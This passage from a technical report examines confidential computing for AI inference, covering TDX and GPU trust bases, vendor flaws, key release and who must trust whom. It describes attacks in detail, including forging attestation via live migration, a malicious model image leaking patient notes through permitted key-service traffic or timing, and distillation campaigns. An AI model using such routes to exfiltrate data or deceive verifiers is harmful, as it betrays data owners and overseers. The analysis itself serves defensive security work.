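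AMD's reply to TEE.fail partly supports this complaint. It refers readers to the threat table in the 2020 white paper. The table lists two physical attacks, offline analysis of memory chips and active corruption of memory while the guest runs. TEE.fail does neither, because it passively reads a live bus. The accompanying text excludes "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", which also involve tampering. In its separate guidance on ciphertext, AMD does mention an attacker who monitors the memory bus. But a customer who checked only the threat table could reasonably have concluded that AMD had not settled whether passive bus reads were in scope.

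Stating limits openly is still better than silence, and some documents do it well. The TF-RMM contributors record for each threat whether the countermeasures exist and what work remains. In the April 2026 edition, they say they have not yet used fuzz testing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs to find bugs. NVIDIA's reference architecture lists what it does not protect against directly after what it does, so Wombatech's complaint no longer applies to it.

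Customers also need to know how much risk the exclusions leave in practice. ANSSI judges that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks, and this is one of the attackers the hospital most wants to stop.

A vendor's exclusions can also carry over into the independent reviews that customers rely on. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, it acknowledged the known risk of side channels but excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns. A clean result would therefore not have shown the hospital whether TDX was vulnerable to the kind of leak that TDXRay exploits.

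## What stays trusted, and how large the trusted computing base is

The vendors' promises hold only if every part of the TCB works as intended. Intel's list of those parts for TDX is short: the processor hardware, the TDX module, a family of Intel-signed startup programs and an enclave that signs attestation reports. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), Google's first review of the technology, gives this list.

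The hospital also has to trust the other components its notes pass through: a guest operating system, a GPU and an inference server, which is the program that runs the model and answers requests. The inventory below assumes a server with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs.

### What Intel supplies

Microcode is a layer of updatable instructions inside the processor that controls how it carries out complex operations. Intel signs its microcode updates and encrypts them so that outsiders cannot read them. Each update contains MCHECK, a program that runs at startup and checks the settings made by the boot firmware, which belongs to the untrusted host. For example, MCHECK confirms that no two addresses lead to the same physical memory, because a host that could arrange this might reach the memory region that holds the TDX module.

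Google has reviewed TDX twice without seeing MCHECK's source code. During the first review, Intel's engineers told Aktas and colleagues that MCHECK blocks many attacks, but the reviewers could not confirm this. They objected to its reliance on secrecy and urged Intel to publish it. Three years later, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) described MCHECK's operation as "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

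Two loaders then install the TDX module. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), one loader verifies and starts the other, which measures the module, installs it and records its hash. Intel writes and signs all three programs. It has also published their source code, and its *tdx-module* repository explains how to rebuild a file identical to the official release, so anyone can check that the published source matches the module Intel distributes.

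The initial loader is one of Intel's authenticated code modules, signed programs that all run with the same privileges. The first TDX processors could load four others, which Aktas and colleagues list but did not examine. Each can access TDX's protected memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose every CVM on the machine.

The quoting enclave is a separate SGX enclave on the host. The CVM gets a local report from the TDX module and passes it to the quoting enclave, which signs it so a remote party can verify it. TDX therefore depends on SGX for attestation, and Intel will need another signer for Xeon generations that drop SGX.

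The attestation report includes these components' security version numbers, which Intel raises when it fixes a vulnerability. A version number is weaker evidence than a hash because it indicates only which fixes Intel says a component has, rather than identifying the exact code.

### What the operator and the model company add

ANSSI divides the TCB into a manufacturer TCB and a user-provided TCB. The manufacturer TCB is the processor, including its memory controller and encryption engine, and the firmware that the vendor signs. The user-provided TCB is all the software that runs inside the TEE. In the simplest case, customers write all of that software themselves and have to trust the manufacturer but not the cloud provider.

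ANSSI found that real deployments rarely work this way, because the operator often supplies part of the user-provided TCB, such as the virtual firmware or the virtual TPM. The virtual firmware starts a virtual machine much as a BIOS starts a physical one. The virtual TPM is a software version of the trusted platform module, a chip that stores measurements of each startup stage. Customers typically control neither. They often cannot read the code either, so they can learn little about what the virtual firmware does even from a correct hash of it. Some providers run the virtual TPM beside the hypervisor, outside the CVM, where customers could not verify it even if its source were public.

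The virtual firmware matters because the measurements of later stages depend on it. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes the registers that TDX uses. When the host creates a CVM, the hardware stores a hash of the virtual firmware in a register that cannot change afterwards. Four more registers record later events. Each update replaces the register's value with

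new value = SHA-384(old value, new data),

where SHA-384 is a hash function. Software can add entries this way but cannot remove them. The kernel image can also contain a single hash that covers every block of the main filesystem, so a measurement of that image extends to the inference server's files. But if the virtual firmware measures the wrong kernel, everything recorded after it is worthless.

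Cloud services can enlarge the TCB further. When a provider's monitoring agents, databases or key management handle user data, ANSSI considers the TCB to be effectively the provider's entire environment. Customers who bring their own encryption key must still trust the provider to use it as instructed.

Management tools create a similar problem. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a system for deploying and managing containers, can open a session with full privileges inside a CVM. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the administrator enters through an approved interface. Their design releases keys only to an attested application and disables memory dumps in the guest. This protects the data from the administrator but adds a kernel module, a runtime and a key-release service to the TCB.

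ANSSI's term "user-provided" is also misleading for the hospital, which provides none of this software. The model company and the operator do.

### The GPU's closed components

The GPU brings in a second manufacturer, whose security firmware is closed. The best public account is by Gu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They identified three small processors inside the H100 that do most of the security work:

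- The Foundation Security Processor checks the signatures on other firmware before launching it.
- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor, called SEC2, decrypts and verifies incoming data, erases freed memory and appears to produce the attestation report.

NVIDIA's public statements conflict on which processor handles attestation. A talk by its engineers assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but the conflict shows how little information outside reviewers have. On some boards, the startup chain begins when a chip from another company, Microchip, checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware.

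Gu and colleagues also measured how well the GPU's firewall hides its control registers from the host. They read about 4.2 million register positions with confidential mode off and then on. The share returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94 percent to about 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions. The firewall works for most registers, but NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they are harmless.

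NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the guest's kernel, but not for the user-mode driver or the runtime for CUDA, its platform for running general programs on GPUs. Gu and colleagues found six types of data path between the CVM and the GPU, but could not rate the CUDA path for confidentiality or integrity because of this closed code. This gap affects the hospital directly because its inference server uses CUDA to run the model.

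GPU attestation depends on NVIDIA too. The GPU's report contains hashes of its firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads the expected values from one NVIDIA service and checks for revoked certificates with another. If the hashes match the expected values, the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, but only NVIDIA knows what that firmware contains.

### The inventory

| Component | Who writes it | Can outsiders read the source? | Does attestation cover it? |
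|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and microcode | Intel | No | By version number |
| MCHECK | Intel | No | Through the microcode version |
| Loaders | Intel | Yes | By version number |
| TDX module | Intel | Yes | By hash and version number |
| Quoting enclave | Intel | Yes, but Google reviewed neither version | It signs the report |
| Virtual firmware | Often the operator | Often not | By hash |
| Virtual TPM, if used | Often the operator | Often not | Not if it runs outside the CVM |
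| Guest kernel | Linux developers | Yes | If the firmware measures it |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | No | By hash, against NVIDIA's values |
| GPU driver and CUDA | NVIDIA | Kernel part only | If the guest image's measurement includes it |
| Inference server | Model company and its suppliers | Depends on the product | If the guest image's measurement includes it |
| Key-release service | Model company or a third party | Depends on the product | Only if it runs in its own TEE |
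| Vendors' signing keys | Intel and NVIDIA | Secret by design | No |

Open source and attestation are most useful together, but only a few of the components the hospital trusts have both, including the TDX module. The GPU firmware has a hash but no public source, and an open-source inference server that nobody measures could differ from its published code.

### Counting lines of code

Reviewers often use lines of code to estimate how much could go wrong. By this measure, the guest kernel is much larger than the firmware that protects it. Linux 7.2 has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), and the newer 7.4 has nearly 42 million, according to Linux Magazine.

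Those totals greatly overstate how much code one guest runs. Drivers make up more than half of the code, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and a virtual machine needs few of them. *Asterinas* (2025) offers a fairer measure, linked code size, which counts only the lines that end up in the finished program. This report has no such count for the hospital's guest. If only a tenth of Linux 7.2 ended up in it, the kernel would still have more than 4 million lines, and the inference server and its libraries would add more.

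Those additions can be substantial. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, the guest ran Ubuntu, the container software Docker and NVIDIA's Triton inference server, with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM executing the model. A serious flaw in any of these could let an attacker get the notes without going through the hypervisor.

The managing firmware is much smaller. *CAEC* (2025), a proposal for letting Arm CVMs share memory, adds 1,825 lines to version 0.5.0 of Arm's RMM and puts the increase at 6 percent, which implies that the RMM has about 30,000 lines. The RMM also includes outside libraries for encryption, attestation tokens and communication with devices, according to Trusted Firmware's *Readme for TF-RMM*.

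The RMM relies on Trusted Firmware-A, the reference firmware that runs at the processor's highest privilege level. The version used in *CCX* (2026), a project to run SGX programs on Arm, has about 593,000 lines of code, of which 143,000 belong to a cryptographic library. The RMM and Trusted Firmware-A together are about 20 times the size of the RMM alone, so citing only the RMM would greatly understate Arm's TCB.

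New features make this firmware larger. Swidowski and colleagues found that version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define metadata, processor settings and the state tables needed for migration, which leaves 26,828 lines of other code. The increase is larger than the estimate above for Arm's entire RMM.

Most of the growth supports live migration, which moves a running CVM to another machine, and partitioning, which lets a CVM contain further virtual machines. All CVMs on a server share one TDX module, so the hospital's TCB includes the migration code even if the model company never moves its CVM.

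Removing the hypervisor from the trusted computing base still has some value, but marketing that describes a confidential VM's trusted computing base as small usually refers to the firmware and leaves out the guest.

Customers can choose a smaller guest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares TDX, where users must trust the whole guest operating system and its services, with SGX, where a minimal library operating system can be enough. A library operating system provides only the functions that one application needs. ANSSI argues that such frameworks lose much of the benefit of a small enclave because they bring in compatibility code that is often unverified. Library operating systems can still be far smaller than Linux, but SGX's lack of GPU support rules it out for the hospital's model.

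Asterinas is an operating system that can run Linux programs and is written mainly in the safe part of Rust, which prevents many memory errors. By its developers' count, memory safety depends on 10,571 lines, or 14 percent of the linked code, which totals about 75,000 lines. The other 86 percent can still contain logical errors that leak data, so those lines remain in the hospital's TCB even though the developers exclude them from theirs.

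### Parties and exposure

A trusted computing base with few lines of code can still involve many parties. The hospital depends on Intel, NVIDIA, perhaps Microchip, the operator's virtual firmware, the Linux developers, the model company and whoever runs the key-release service. It would have to trust most of them on an ordinary server too. Confidential computing mainly reduces how much the hospital must trust the operator, but the hospital must now also trust the chip makers to attest to what the server runs.

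These parties also have different interests. A neutral third party could run the key-release service and check the evidence for both the hospital and the model company, but both would then have to trust another organisation, and ANSSI warns that this adds another possible cause of an outage.

The number of lines is also a poor guide to how easily an attacker can reach the code. The initial loader takes only six direct inputs and runs while all other processor cores are idle, although the host controls much of the machine's configuration around it. MCHECK can run only during startup. The TDX module is far more exposed because the hypervisor calls it throughout a CVM's life to assign memory, schedule processors and migrate the CVM. Aktas and colleagues describe the module as essentially a second hypervisor between the host and the guest. Google's second review found a flaw in it that let the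 host fully compromise a CVM, and Intel has since fixed the flaw.

Much of the guest kernel never processes input from the host. The inference server processes text from anyone allowed to use the model, so attackers may be able to reach it without access to the host machine. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the TDX module, the guest's interfaces to the host, and the inference server, and worry less about the total number of lines of code.

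### The vendor as root of trust

Everything in the inventory depends on a chip maker's keys. Intel and AMD use one kind of key to sign firmware and another to certify that an attestation report comes from a genuine chip. Someone with the firmware keys could sign a malicious TDX module, and someone with the attestation keys could make an unprotected machine look protected.

Reproducible builds limit what a stolen or misused firmware key can do. A secretly altered TDX module would have a different hash from the public release, and a customer who compared the two could notice. This safeguard does not exist for encrypted microcode or NVIDIA's closed firmware, and it fails if the attacker can also forge the attestation report.

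A government could get the same result by ordering a vendor to help. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so switching from Intel to AMD would not remove this risk for a European hospital. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that none of the main processor platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and that no suitable evaluation profile existed. Customers therefore rely on the vendors' documents and independent research.

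A vendor can also lose control of which microcode its processors accept, even if its signing key stays secret. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its processors would accept forged microcode, a flaw known as EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161). *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' explanation of the cause.

A digital signature normally covers a hash of a file. If someone can make a different file with the same hash, the old signature is also valid for the new file. A proper hash function makes this practically impossible. AMD instead used CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can construct different inputs that produce the same output.

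All the affected processors used the same key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would have endangered the others. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a public document from NIST, the American standards institute, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. They could then make microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's without having AMD's private signing key, so even perfect protection of the private key would not have prevented the attack.

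AMD rated the flaw as high severity because malicious microcode could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP guest. The attacker needs administrator privileges on the host, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect guests from host administrators.

AMD replaced the faulty check with a secure hash function and gave its customers a fix on 17 December 2024. Google published the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after reporting it, and held back the details until March to give users time to update. Early reports such as TechSpot's listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, and AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April.

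The repair also depended on other companies. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the hardware maker, because an operating system update loads too late during startup. The operator has to install the BIOS update, and the hospital cannot do so from inside the guest. But AMD's attestation report shows whether the fix is in place. If the model company runs its service on AMD processors, its key-release service should require a minimum version, since a genuine AMD signature alone does not show that the machine has the fix.

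## Model owner, data owner and operator as adversaries of one another

The model company protects its weights by setting the conditions under which the key-release service hands them over. The hospital has a different secret, which the model company, among others, might want.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, assumes that the model owner, data owner and operator do not trust one another. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the model's mathematical operations. The data owner wants to hide inputs and outputs. The operator wants to host the service and assure both owners that it cannot see the model or the data. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the operator also worries that a customer's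 workload may contain malicious code that tries to break out onto the host.

In the hospital's case, the parties want the following division of knowledge.

| Information | Model company | Hospital | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and decryption key | Yes | No | No |
| Patient notes | No | Yes | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Code that processes the notes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
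| Size and timing of requests | Only if the hospital agrees | Yes | Yes, unavoidably |

The hardware protects the model and the data from the operator, within the limits that the vendors set. It does much less to protect the model company and the hospital from each other, because the company writes the code that reads the hospital's notes, and the hospital receives the answers that the weights produce.

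### Two aims that need separate designs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish confidential data (the inputs and outputs) from confidential models (the weights and architecture). A system can protect either one without the other because the two enter the TEE by different routes.

If a load balancer decrypts requests outside the CVM, the operator can read the hospital's notes but not the model's weights. If the hospital instead ran a model with published weights in a CVM and kept its requests encrypted until they were inside, the operator could not read the notes, and there would be no secret model to protect.

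The model can also leak even if the notes stay safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn in a white paper that if the model company keeps the key that decrypts its weights in the operator's key management service, the operator could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. An intruder who took over the model company's cloud account could do the same by editing the rules. The company can run its own key service elsewhere, but then it has to secure that service and check attestation evidence correctly, which the white paper describes as potentially challenging.

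The white paper also requires different levels of proof for the model owner and the data owner. The model owner must be able to confirm which program receives the weights. The corresponding check is optional for the data owner, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a data owner without it has to trust the model owner. A service could therefore meet their basic standard for confidential data even if the hospital can only rely on the model company's word about what happens to its notes.

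### Who trusts whom in NVIDIA's architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture divides the work among seven roles. The table condenses the virtual machine edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

| Role | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved workload, protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, data stores and operational logs |
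| Enterprise data owner | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Availability, correct launch, approved operation | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Correct protection software, measurements, patches, enforcing key release | Model keys in production, unless it runs the key service |
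| Application developer | Application behaviour, authorisation, logging under the data owner's policy | Unencrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy, keeping an audit record | Host or virtual machine administration, by default |
| End user | Sending permitted inputs to approved applications | Model internals, administrative control |

The model provider's row has a gap because NVIDIA keeps the provider away from stored data and logs but trusts it to define the workload, where the notes are unencrypted. In this edition, the provider also owns the contents of the guest image. NVIDIA states elsewhere that the model provider does not see inputs or outputs, but this is true only if the provider's own software does not send them out.

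In the Kubernetes edition, NVIDIA splits this responsibility, assigning the guest operating system to the confidential computing software provider and leaving the serving code and workload image to the model provider. A second company could then limit what the serving code may do, though that code still has to read the notes.

The key-release authority need not be independent either. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider runs the attestation verifier, the key-release service and the service that holds the expected measurements, or contracts someone else to run them. The provider can therefore write the image, declare its hash correct and run the service that checks it. This is reasonable for protecting the weights, but it gives the hospital no independent evidence about the code.

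### Letting the hospital check secret code

The hospital wants someone it trusts to read the code that handles its notes, but NVIDIA counts the serving code and licensing logic, as well as the weights, among the things the model provider needs to protect.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic resolve the conflict by making the program public and keeping only the model secret. The image contains a generic loader that decrypts a model, runs it and returns the output. The loader must contain no secrets, since anyone who obtains the image could reverse-engineer it. The weights and architecture arrive later as encrypted data. One loader can serve many models and may rarely change, so a careful review stays useful for longer. The source must be open to the hospital because the white paper's alternative, shared source, makes only the model owner and the operator co-owners of the code.

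An open loader works only if it can treat the whole model as data. A company whose advantage lies partly in its serving code, such as its own GPU routines, would have to either publish that code or have the loader run it as a secret program. If the code stayed secret, the hospital would again be sending its notes to code it cannot read.

Published source also helps little if the running program differs from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the assurance broken if one party alone controls the build. A reproducible build solves this if it covers every stage: compiling the program, building the container and packaging the final image. Where this isn't possible, they suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source.

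An outside auditor can examine the model company's code while it stays secret from the hospital, which then trusts the auditor instead of the company. The audit covers only the version examined, so the hospital needs that version's hash from the auditor and must reject any updated image until someone has audited it. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes automating part of this work with a checker inside the enclave that tests secret code against a privacy policy, so that no outsider has to read the code.

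For the hospital, the open loader with a reproducible build is the strongest of these options because it doesn't depend on any one party's honesty, but it requires the model company to give up the most.

### Confining code that nobody may read

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. The hospital can therefore inspect the sandbox instead of the model company's code inside it.

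Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, placed such a sandbox inside SGX enclaves. The enclave kept the operator out, and the sandbox kept the service provider's code from leaking the user's data. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, write that Ryoan let data move only along a fixed route between processing modules and reset every sandbox after each request, so that code could not carry one user's secrets into a later request. *Confidential Attestation* puts Ryoan's overhead at 100 percent on genetic data and notes that its developers tested it on a software emulator. A strict reset would also slow a language model server, which saves time by keeping a conversation's KV cache.

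*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied the Ryoan sandbox to model training, so that a service provider could keep its model design secret and a customer could keep its training data secret. The provider's secret code ran in the sandbox, and a public machine-learning toolchain ran outside the sandbox but inside the enclave. The code could use the toolchain only through an interface that the sandbox controlled. Hunt and colleagues concluded that SGX alone could not protect both secrets, because an enclave protects trusted code from an untrusted machine, and the customer could not trust secret code that it could not check.

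Thijsman and colleagues' 2cVM is a current successor. It runs each party's code as a separate WebAssembly component inside a CVM. WebAssembly is a program format whose code can reach files or the network only if the surrounding runtime grants access. A run has four steps:

1. The parties agree on a manifest that names the participants, the components, the permitted connections and who may collect each output.
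2. One party submits the manifest to a trusted agent in the CVM, which then refuses any replacement.
3. Each party obtains an attestation report and a signed copy of the manifest, and sends its code or data only if both are correct.
4. The agent inspects each component, rejects any that requests access beyond the manifest, and runs the rest.

The hospital's manifest would let the model company's code read the notes and write a summary that only the hospital could collect. The company could keep its code secret, but everyone would need to be able to read or audit the agent and the runtime.

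The slowdown depends on how a program uses memory. A matrix calculation took about 6 percent longer than without protection, while database inserts and lookups ran at roughly half speed. A small classifier for handwritten digits took 14 percent longer. Thijsman and colleagues ran these tests on a 16-core processor and did not test a large language model on GPUs, so the slowdown for the hospital's service is unknown. Nobody has formally audited the prototype, and it does not yet verify the identity of participants who submit code.

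Work on sandboxes for larger AI systems has started. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) presents Citadel++, which sandboxes a model owner's training code inside CVMs and can use GPUs that have their own protection. Its developers added the sandbox because Confidential Containers, the open-source software that NVIDIA's Kubernetes design also uses, is designed on the assumption that code in the container will not break confidentiality.

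AI agents that call outside tools involve more parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) lists model providers, agent providers and tool providers as well as users and the cloud operator. The paper's system, Omega, checks every outside action against a policy. But Omega assumes that any component it has measured and approved behaves as attested, so approval is a weak safeguard against a component that was malicious from the start.

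### A malicious image from the model company

Suppose the model company puts a function in its image that sends the company a copy of each note. The company also sets the expected hash, so the image passes attestation even though its code is unsafe. Memory encryption helps the company hide the copying, because it prevents the operator from looking inside the guest.

NVIDIA's list of exclusions covers this case, but the conclusion of its reference architecture still states: "The data is secure."

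Blocking outgoing traffic helps, but notes could still leak. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* permits outgoing connections only to the key service, the image registry and NVIDIA's source of verification data. It also bans remote shells and keeps the content of requests out of the logs. But the model company may run the key service, and a malicious image could hide notes in its encrypted messages to that service. A firewall would let these messages through because the address is permitted. The hospital could close this route by having an independent organisation run the key service, or by using a sandbox that separates the code handling notes from the code that fetches keys.

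A sandbox cannot check what a program puts into an output it is allowed to produce. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filters that examine outputs before release. If only the hospital receives the summaries, a message hidden in them does not reach the model company. Error reports or usage statistics sent to the company could also carry hidden messages, so the hospital should treat these as outputs too.

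### Copying the model through its answers

The hospital, or someone using its account, can attack the model company through distillation, without breaking into anything. Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a customer can do it without permission by sending many prompts and training on the answers. The resulting model can acquire some of the abilities that made the original weights valuable, even though it does not contain those weights.

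Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to campaigns by the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to stop them.

A TEE cannot prevent distillation, because the customer is entitled to the answers. Confidential inference may also make distillation harder to detect. A company that serves its model through its own interface can examine prompts for suspicious patterns, but under NVIDIA's architecture the model provider sees neither prompts nor answers. NVIDIA also advertises less dependence on metered use. At ten requests a second, the hospital's server would produce 16 million answers in less than 19 days.

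The model company could build a usage limit or an automatic check for suspicious prompts into the attested image. Either would have to run without sending the notes to the company, and the hospital would reasonably want to inspect it. A limit that allows normal hospital work would slow copying but not stop it. Beyond these measures, the company has to rely on its contract and on choosing its customers carefully.

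### When two parties cooperate or are the same company

The hospital is most at risk when the model company and the operator cooperate. In NVIDIA's template, the platform operator and the security team are responsible for the network settings, so a cooperating operator could remove the limits on outgoing traffic. An in-guest sandbox such as 2cVM does not depend on the operator's firewall, but Thijsman and colleagues note that untrusted code could still transmit data by deliberately delaying its processing, which the operator can observe from outside. Their threat model allows parties to collude, but they leave defences against timing attacks to future work.

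The weights are at risk if the hospital and the operator cooperate, because the hospital can supply unlimited queries and the operator has physical access to the server. With NVIDIA's architecture, one organisation often has both abilities, since the architecture is designed to run proprietary models in environments that the customer controls. This suits the hospital, which can guard its own building and network, but the model company must then decide whether it trusts the customer not to attack the hardware.

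The operator and the model owner can also be the same company, as when an AI developer serves its model from its own machines. The developer has no separate operator to hide the weights from, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of dangerous models may want to hide the weights from their own staff too. This makes the hospital's problem harder, because one company writes the image, runs the host, controls the key service and guards the building.

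Confidential computing does not necessarily help the hospital in this arrangement. NVIDIA offers a deployment mode for AI labs that run dedicated hosts in someone else's infrastructure. This mode protects the lab from the infrastructure owner, who is outside the trust boundary. But NVIDIA says that the lab's "host software and administrators remain trusted", so the mode does not protect the hospital from the lab.

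Chiron assumes that the provider both owns the machines and writes the secret code. It therefore relies on a disinterested third party to distribute the sandbox, and it encrypts each trained model with a key the provider does not know, so that only the customer whose data trained the model can query it. A hospital dealing with a single company needs similar independence, so it should send notes only to an image that outsiders have reviewed and rebuilt, and it should check the attestation itself or choose who does. These steps would keep a dishonest administrator from reading the notes through the host's software, but they would not stop the company from tampering with its own hardware.

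## Security reviews and formal verification of the protecting firmware

The firmware that manages CVMs has to keep the operator out of them, whatever software the model company runs inside. A flaw in this firmware could expose both the hospital's notes and the company's weights at once. Outsiders check the firmware through security reviews, bounded model checking and mathematical proof, and a good result means something different for each method.

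In a security review, specialists read the code and try to break it. They can find flaws but can't show that none remain. A bounded model checker turns a program and a property it should have into a logical formula, following each loop only up to a set number of iterations. A solver then searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds none, the property holds for every input within that loop limit. A proof has no such limit and covers every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, but it is useful only if the model matches the real system and its assumptions are true.

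### Three reviews and an advisory on Intel TDX

Google has reviewed TDX twice, and Microsoft has reviewed it once, jointly with Intel. In Google's first review, Aktas and colleagues spent nine months on version 1.0, considered 81 possible attack vectors and confirmed 10 security flaws. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review of version 1.5 that examined 29 attack vectors, confirmed 6 vulnerabilities and made 15 recommendations for hardening. In Google's second review, in mid-2025, Swidowski and colleagues found 5 vulnerabilities in version 1.5, along with 11 lesser bugs and weaknesses. Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws, which its own employees had found, in an advisory of 11 August.

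| Source | Team | TDX version | Method | Left out | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aktas and colleagues, 2023 | Google | 1.0, before release | Reading code and documents, without TDX hardware | MCHECK's code, quoting enclave | 10 |
| Hania and colleagues, 2024 | Microsoft and Intel | 1.5 | Reading code and documents, running the firmware in an emulator | MCHECK, SGX's part in attestation | 6 |
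| Swidowski and colleagues, 2026 | Google | 1.5 | Reading code, testing on real hardware, searching with language models | MCHECK, quoting enclave | 5 |
| Intel, August 2026 | Intel | 1.5 and 2.0 | Not stated | Not stated | 3 |

Like Google's two reviews, the joint review did not cover MCHECK, the closed program that checks the boot firmware's settings, although Hania and colleagues acknowledge that everything they reviewed relies on it. Aktas and colleagues suspected that a hostile host might make MCHECK miscalculate by lowering the processor's voltage just before it runs. They had no hardware to test this, and a fourth review with the same scope would not settle the question.

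The number of flaws is a poor measure of how safe the firmware is. Intel fixed the 10 flaws from 2023 before any customer could use TDX, and later totals depend partly on what Intel accepts as a vulnerability. In 2025, Google's reviewers found two similar arithmetic errors in the code that reads migration data. Each let a hostile host read some of the TDX module's working memory. Intel gave only one a public vulnerability number because it considered the memory exposed by the other too limited. Intel does not plan to fix another bug that lets the host shut the module down, because a hostile host could switch off the whole machine anyway.

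The August advisory matters to the hospital because a privileged attacker on the host could use the most severe flaw it describes to read and alter protected data. That flaw, which Intel rates 7.0 out of 10, involves improper authentication. The second involves the module's insecure storage of sensitive information, and the third allows a denial of service. Intel does not explain how any of them works. The flaws affect module versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6. Intel had fixed Google's five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, so an operator that installed those releases and then stopped updating still has the August flaws. The model company has to raise the minimum version its key-release service accepts after each round of fixes, or the service will keep sending the weight key to servers with known flaws.

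### A mistake that came back

The worst flaw Google found in its first review was in the initial loader, the signed program that starts the installation of TDX. While it runs, the loader disables the host's interrupt handlers, which are routines the processor jumps to when something needs immediate attention. When exiting, the loader restored these handlers before giving up its own privileges, so the host's code could briefly run with those privileges and compromise every CVM on the machine.

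Aktas and colleagues also found a flaw involving performance counters, which measure how a program uses the processor. The host can configure the processor to write a record to memory when a counter overflows. This setting stayed active while the second loader ran, so the processor could have written the record into memory that only trusted firmware may change. Intel fixed the flaw and searched for similar cases.

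The 2024 review found a related flaw in the TDX module itself, involving Intel Processor Trace, a feature that logs a program's execution. By preparing its own CVM in a certain way, the host could make logging start too early, while the processor was still running the module. Because the host also chose the log's address, it could overwrite the module's code and take control of the module. Intel's fix prevents the host from changing the relevant setting.

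In both cases, the trusted code inherited a monitoring setting from a party it should not have trusted. Aktas and colleagues had warned that many processor registers could interact with TDX and that their own search of them was incomplete. Fixing the problem in one register does little about the others, so a reviewer has to check them all, including some that lack full public documentation.

### How a CVM moves to another server

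Operators move running virtual machines between servers so that they can repair or update a server without interrupting customers. With an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor copies the memory, which it can read. TDX 1.5 has to move a virtual machine without letting the hypervisor read any of its data.

TDX live migration uses a small helper CVM on each server, which Intel calls the migration TD. The two helpers check each other's attestation and exchange encryption keys. The TDX module on the old server uses these keys to encrypt the memory, registers and settings of the CVM being moved. The host transfers the encrypted data to the new server, where another TDX module decrypts it and rebuilds the CVM. The CVM can keep running for most of the transfer, with only a short pause.

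The design makes the helper part of the customer's TCB. Intel offers a reference version, but the operator supplies the policy that determines which servers are acceptable, and the TDX architecture does not check who wrote the helper. The attestation report includes measurements of both the helper and the policy, and the customer has to judge them. Google's 2026 review did not cover the helper, because it was not ready.

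### Forged attestation through migration

When a CVM migrates, the settings that move with it include the record the TDX module uses to build attestation reports. Hania and colleagues noticed that this made the trust circular. A customer could trust a helper only because the attestation report identified it, but during migration only the helper protected the data used to build the report.

A malicious host could exploit this by starting its own CVM with its own helper, which would hand over the keys. The host could then decrypt the record, replace its measurements with those of the model company's approved server and import the result. The TDX module would sign a genuine report for the imported CVM. The key service would accept the report and send the weight key, and a hospital that checked the report itself would send its notes.

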